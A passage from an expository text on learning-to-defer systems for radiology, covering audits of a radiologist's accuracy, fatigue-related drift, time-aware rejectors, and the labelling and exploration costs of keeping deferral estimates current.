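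The hospital could also stop querying when the estimated deferral loss no longer falls, but this rule fails when errors are rare. If the radiologist misreads a group that makes up 2 percent of cases, random querying takes 50 queries on average to reach the first such case, and the estimate may not change until then. The rule would therefore tend to stop the search before it gets the radiologist's most useful answer.

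A more reliable method is to have the radiologist read one random audit set at the start and test each new error model against it. Repeated tests give a bad model more chances to pass. To allow for up to ten tests, the hospital can divide the 5 percent risk by ten, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln0.005}{\ln0.99}\approx527.2,$$

or 528 images. That is much less than ten audits of 299, but it still takes 24.6 hours, and the hospital must never train on the audit answers.

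### Radiologists who change during the day

An audit measures the radiologist's performance only at the time of the readings. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Alshabibi and co-authors in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms at a workshop. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly call healthy, was 82.74 percent in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. Lower specificity alone doesn't show that the readers became less accurate overall, since readers who flag more images may also catch more cancers.

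Mou and colleagues also looked for drift among the 2,571 crowdworkers behind CIFAR-10H, each of whom labelled 200 images in one session. Only 18 lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first half and the second, and nine of these had passed the dataset's attention checks. Chance may explain some of these drops, since a worker with a constant accuracy of 85 percent has about a 2 percent chance of a drop that large.

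Drift matters for deferral only when it changes whether the expert or the classifier is more accurate. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90 percent of one kind of image in the morning and 80 percent in the afternoon. If the classifier is right on 70 percent, the system should defer all day. If the classifier is right on 85 percent, the system should defer in the morning and use the classifier in the afternoon. With equal numbers of images in each half of the day, switching gives 87.5 percent accuracy, while any fixed rule gives 85 percent.

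### A rejector that uses the expert's history

Mou and colleagues let the rejector depend on time as well as the image. It still compares the expert's chance of being right with the classifier's, but the expert's chance can now change during the working session. They train two versions of the system with Mozannar and Sontag's loss. One has a separate deferral score for each position in the session. The other computes the score with a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases. At each step, this network receives the current image's features and whether the expert's last observed answer was right. If the system classified the previous case itself, that answer comes from an earlier case.

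For the main CIFAR-10 test, the researchers simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three of the eighteen crowdworkers over 50 steps. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Expert's pattern | Ignoring time | Separate scores | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
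| Improves, then declines | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

When the researchers replayed the workers' real answers, the recurrent network outperformed the system that ignored time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers.

Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern in advance, and feedback added at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern, adding up to 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop. The recurrent network could also worsen the system's performance after the 50 steps it had trained on. When the third expert was ten points less accurate than before, the system did 1.6 points worse with the network than when it ignored time.

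The chest X-ray test gives weaker evidence about radiologists. The researchers again simulated the expert, this time with a weekly pattern taken from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents. At accuracies typical of real radiologists, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it in what they describe as a stress test. The average area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate images with a finding from those without, then rose from 0.792 to about 0.837.

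This training method also needs many predictions. It used simulated answers for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a real radiologist would need about 2,100 hours to give that many answers. A hospital with a small budget could instead add the time of day to its error model as a feature.

### What one sitting measures

If the radiologist answers every query in one sitting, the hospital learns only how they read in that hour. A system fitted to early-morning readings would defer too often in the late morning if the radiologist tires as the workshop readers seem to have.

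An adaptive algorithm can make this worse, because it tends to query near the boundary of the error region late in the session. If the radiologist is tired by then, the error model will learn the extra mistakes as a feature of those images, and DoD may discard the correct model. The hospital can detect this by mixing a few random images into every part of the session. If accuracy on those images also falls, the cause is probably the time in the session rather than the type of image.

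In the cut-off example, choosing the queries in three batches of nine gave most of the benefit of choosing each one separately. Each batch takes about 25 minutes, so the hospital could schedule them at different hours on different days.

Watching for errors is too slow to catch fatigue in a single radiologist as it happens. By a normal approximation, it takes about 133 readings to tell an error rate of 20 percent from one of 10 percent, with a 5 percent risk of mistaking either rate for the other. At 2.79 minutes each, those readings take 6.2 hours, which is nearly the whole shift. Recurring patterns are easier to learn because the hospital can combine readings from the same hour on many days.

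### What the system cannot observe in use

Once the system is running, the radiologist reads only the images it defers, so the hospital can't see which of the others they would misread. Those errors do no harm while the classifier handles these images, but the hospital also can't see where the radiologist has become better than the classifier.

The system can therefore stop deferring to a radiologist after one bad week, much as a crowdsourcing rule can drop a good worker after a few early mistakes. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

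*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar trap in which the machine's accuracy is unknown. A large language model answers questions, and the system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the question to an expert, who is assumed to be always correct. Suppose the model is right on 60 percent of questions at a certain confidence level, and deferring is worthwhile whenever its accuracy is below 80 percent. If the first three answers the expert reviews are all right, which has a 22 percent chance, the estimated accuracy is 100 percent. The system then accepts every later answer at that level, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

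Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest accuracy that is still plausible. After $n$ reviews without a mistake, out of $T$ questions in total, that value is

$$(T\ln T)^{-1/n}.$$

For 10,000 questions, the lowest plausible accuracy passes 80 percent only after 52 correct answers in a row. A hospital that wants to keep learning about a radiologist needs to use the highest plausible accuracy instead, so that the system keeps deferring until it has good evidence that it shouldn't.

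### Paying for exploration

*Learning with Labeling Induced Abstentions* (Amin, DeSalvo and Rostamizadeh, 2021) works out how much additional labelling such a system needs. Its example is a video site that sends some uploads to human reviewers. The site treats the reviewers' decisions as correct and uses them both as the final answers on those videos and as training data for the model that judges the rest. The training labels therefore come only from videos that the model doesn't have to judge.

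Let $\rho$ be the largest share of cases that the final rule may send to reviewers, and let $\eta$ be the lowest error rate that any allowed model and rule can achieve on the cases they keep. Amin and colleagues prove that in the worst case, learning at the usual rate from $T$ cases takes at least on the order of

$$(\rho+\eta)\,T$$

labels. A system that requests labels only where its final rule would send cases to reviewers cannot learn at that rate. With $\rho=20$ percent, $\eta=3$ percent and 10,000 videos, the formula gives 2,000 labels for routine review and 300 for exploration, ignoring constants.

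Their main algorithm sends reviewers every video that its current rule selects. It also requests some of the other labels at random, more often where the surviving candidates differ more in estimated loss. This algorithm is too slow for large model classes, so they also tested a simpler version that makes no separate exploratory requests. Its rule combines cases where the model is likely to be wrong with cases where it is unsure. The simpler version did better than the alternatives on eight of ten datasets when each method could request labels for 20 percent of cases. That result is encouraging, but the theoretical guarantee does not cover this version.

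In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the system explores by choosing at random among all the labels and available experts. It does this on case $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half, so the probability falls to 10 percent by case 1,000 and 5 percent by case 8,000. Exploring less often would reduce the loss from random choices, but each exploratory answer would then need a larger weight, which makes the estimates noisier. The chosen rate balances these two effects and leads to the regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

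Over 10,000 cases, this adds up to about 694 random decisions. With two possible diagnoses and one radiologist, about 463 of them would be randomly chosen diagnoses, which no hospital could accept. The method needs random decisions because it assumes that the system learns only whether its chosen action was right. A hospital that eventually learns the true label can evaluate the classifier on every case, so it only has to explore the radiologist's answers, which it can do by sending the radiologist some of the images the system would have diagnosed itself. The classifier's diagnosis is still available for those patients, so the extra reading takes time but need not reduce accuracy.

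Suppose the hospital takes 100 X-rays a day, defers 20 and sends the radiologist a random 5 percent of the other 80. These four extra readings take about 11 minutes. With this sampling, every image again has a chance of reaching the radiologist, which inverse-probability weighting requires. To estimate the radiologist's error rate over all images, the hospital counts each extra reading 20 times and each reading of a deferred image once.

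If the radiologist starts to misread a group that makes up 5 percent of the kept images, the extra readings have a 95 percent chance of including at least one image from that group within 15 days. For a group that makes up 1 percent, this takes 75 days. Several mismatches of the same kind are a good reason to query that group again, while a general rise in errors calls for a new random sample.

The images can change as well as the radiologist. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose switching between deferral policies according to how uncertain the models are, and report that this outperformed existing methods in fraud detection. Switching policies can limit the errors from such a change while the hospital collects new answers. Since random checks take weeks to reveal a small change, the hospital should also schedule a new audit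 whenever it installs a new scanner, starts serving different patients or replaces the classifier.
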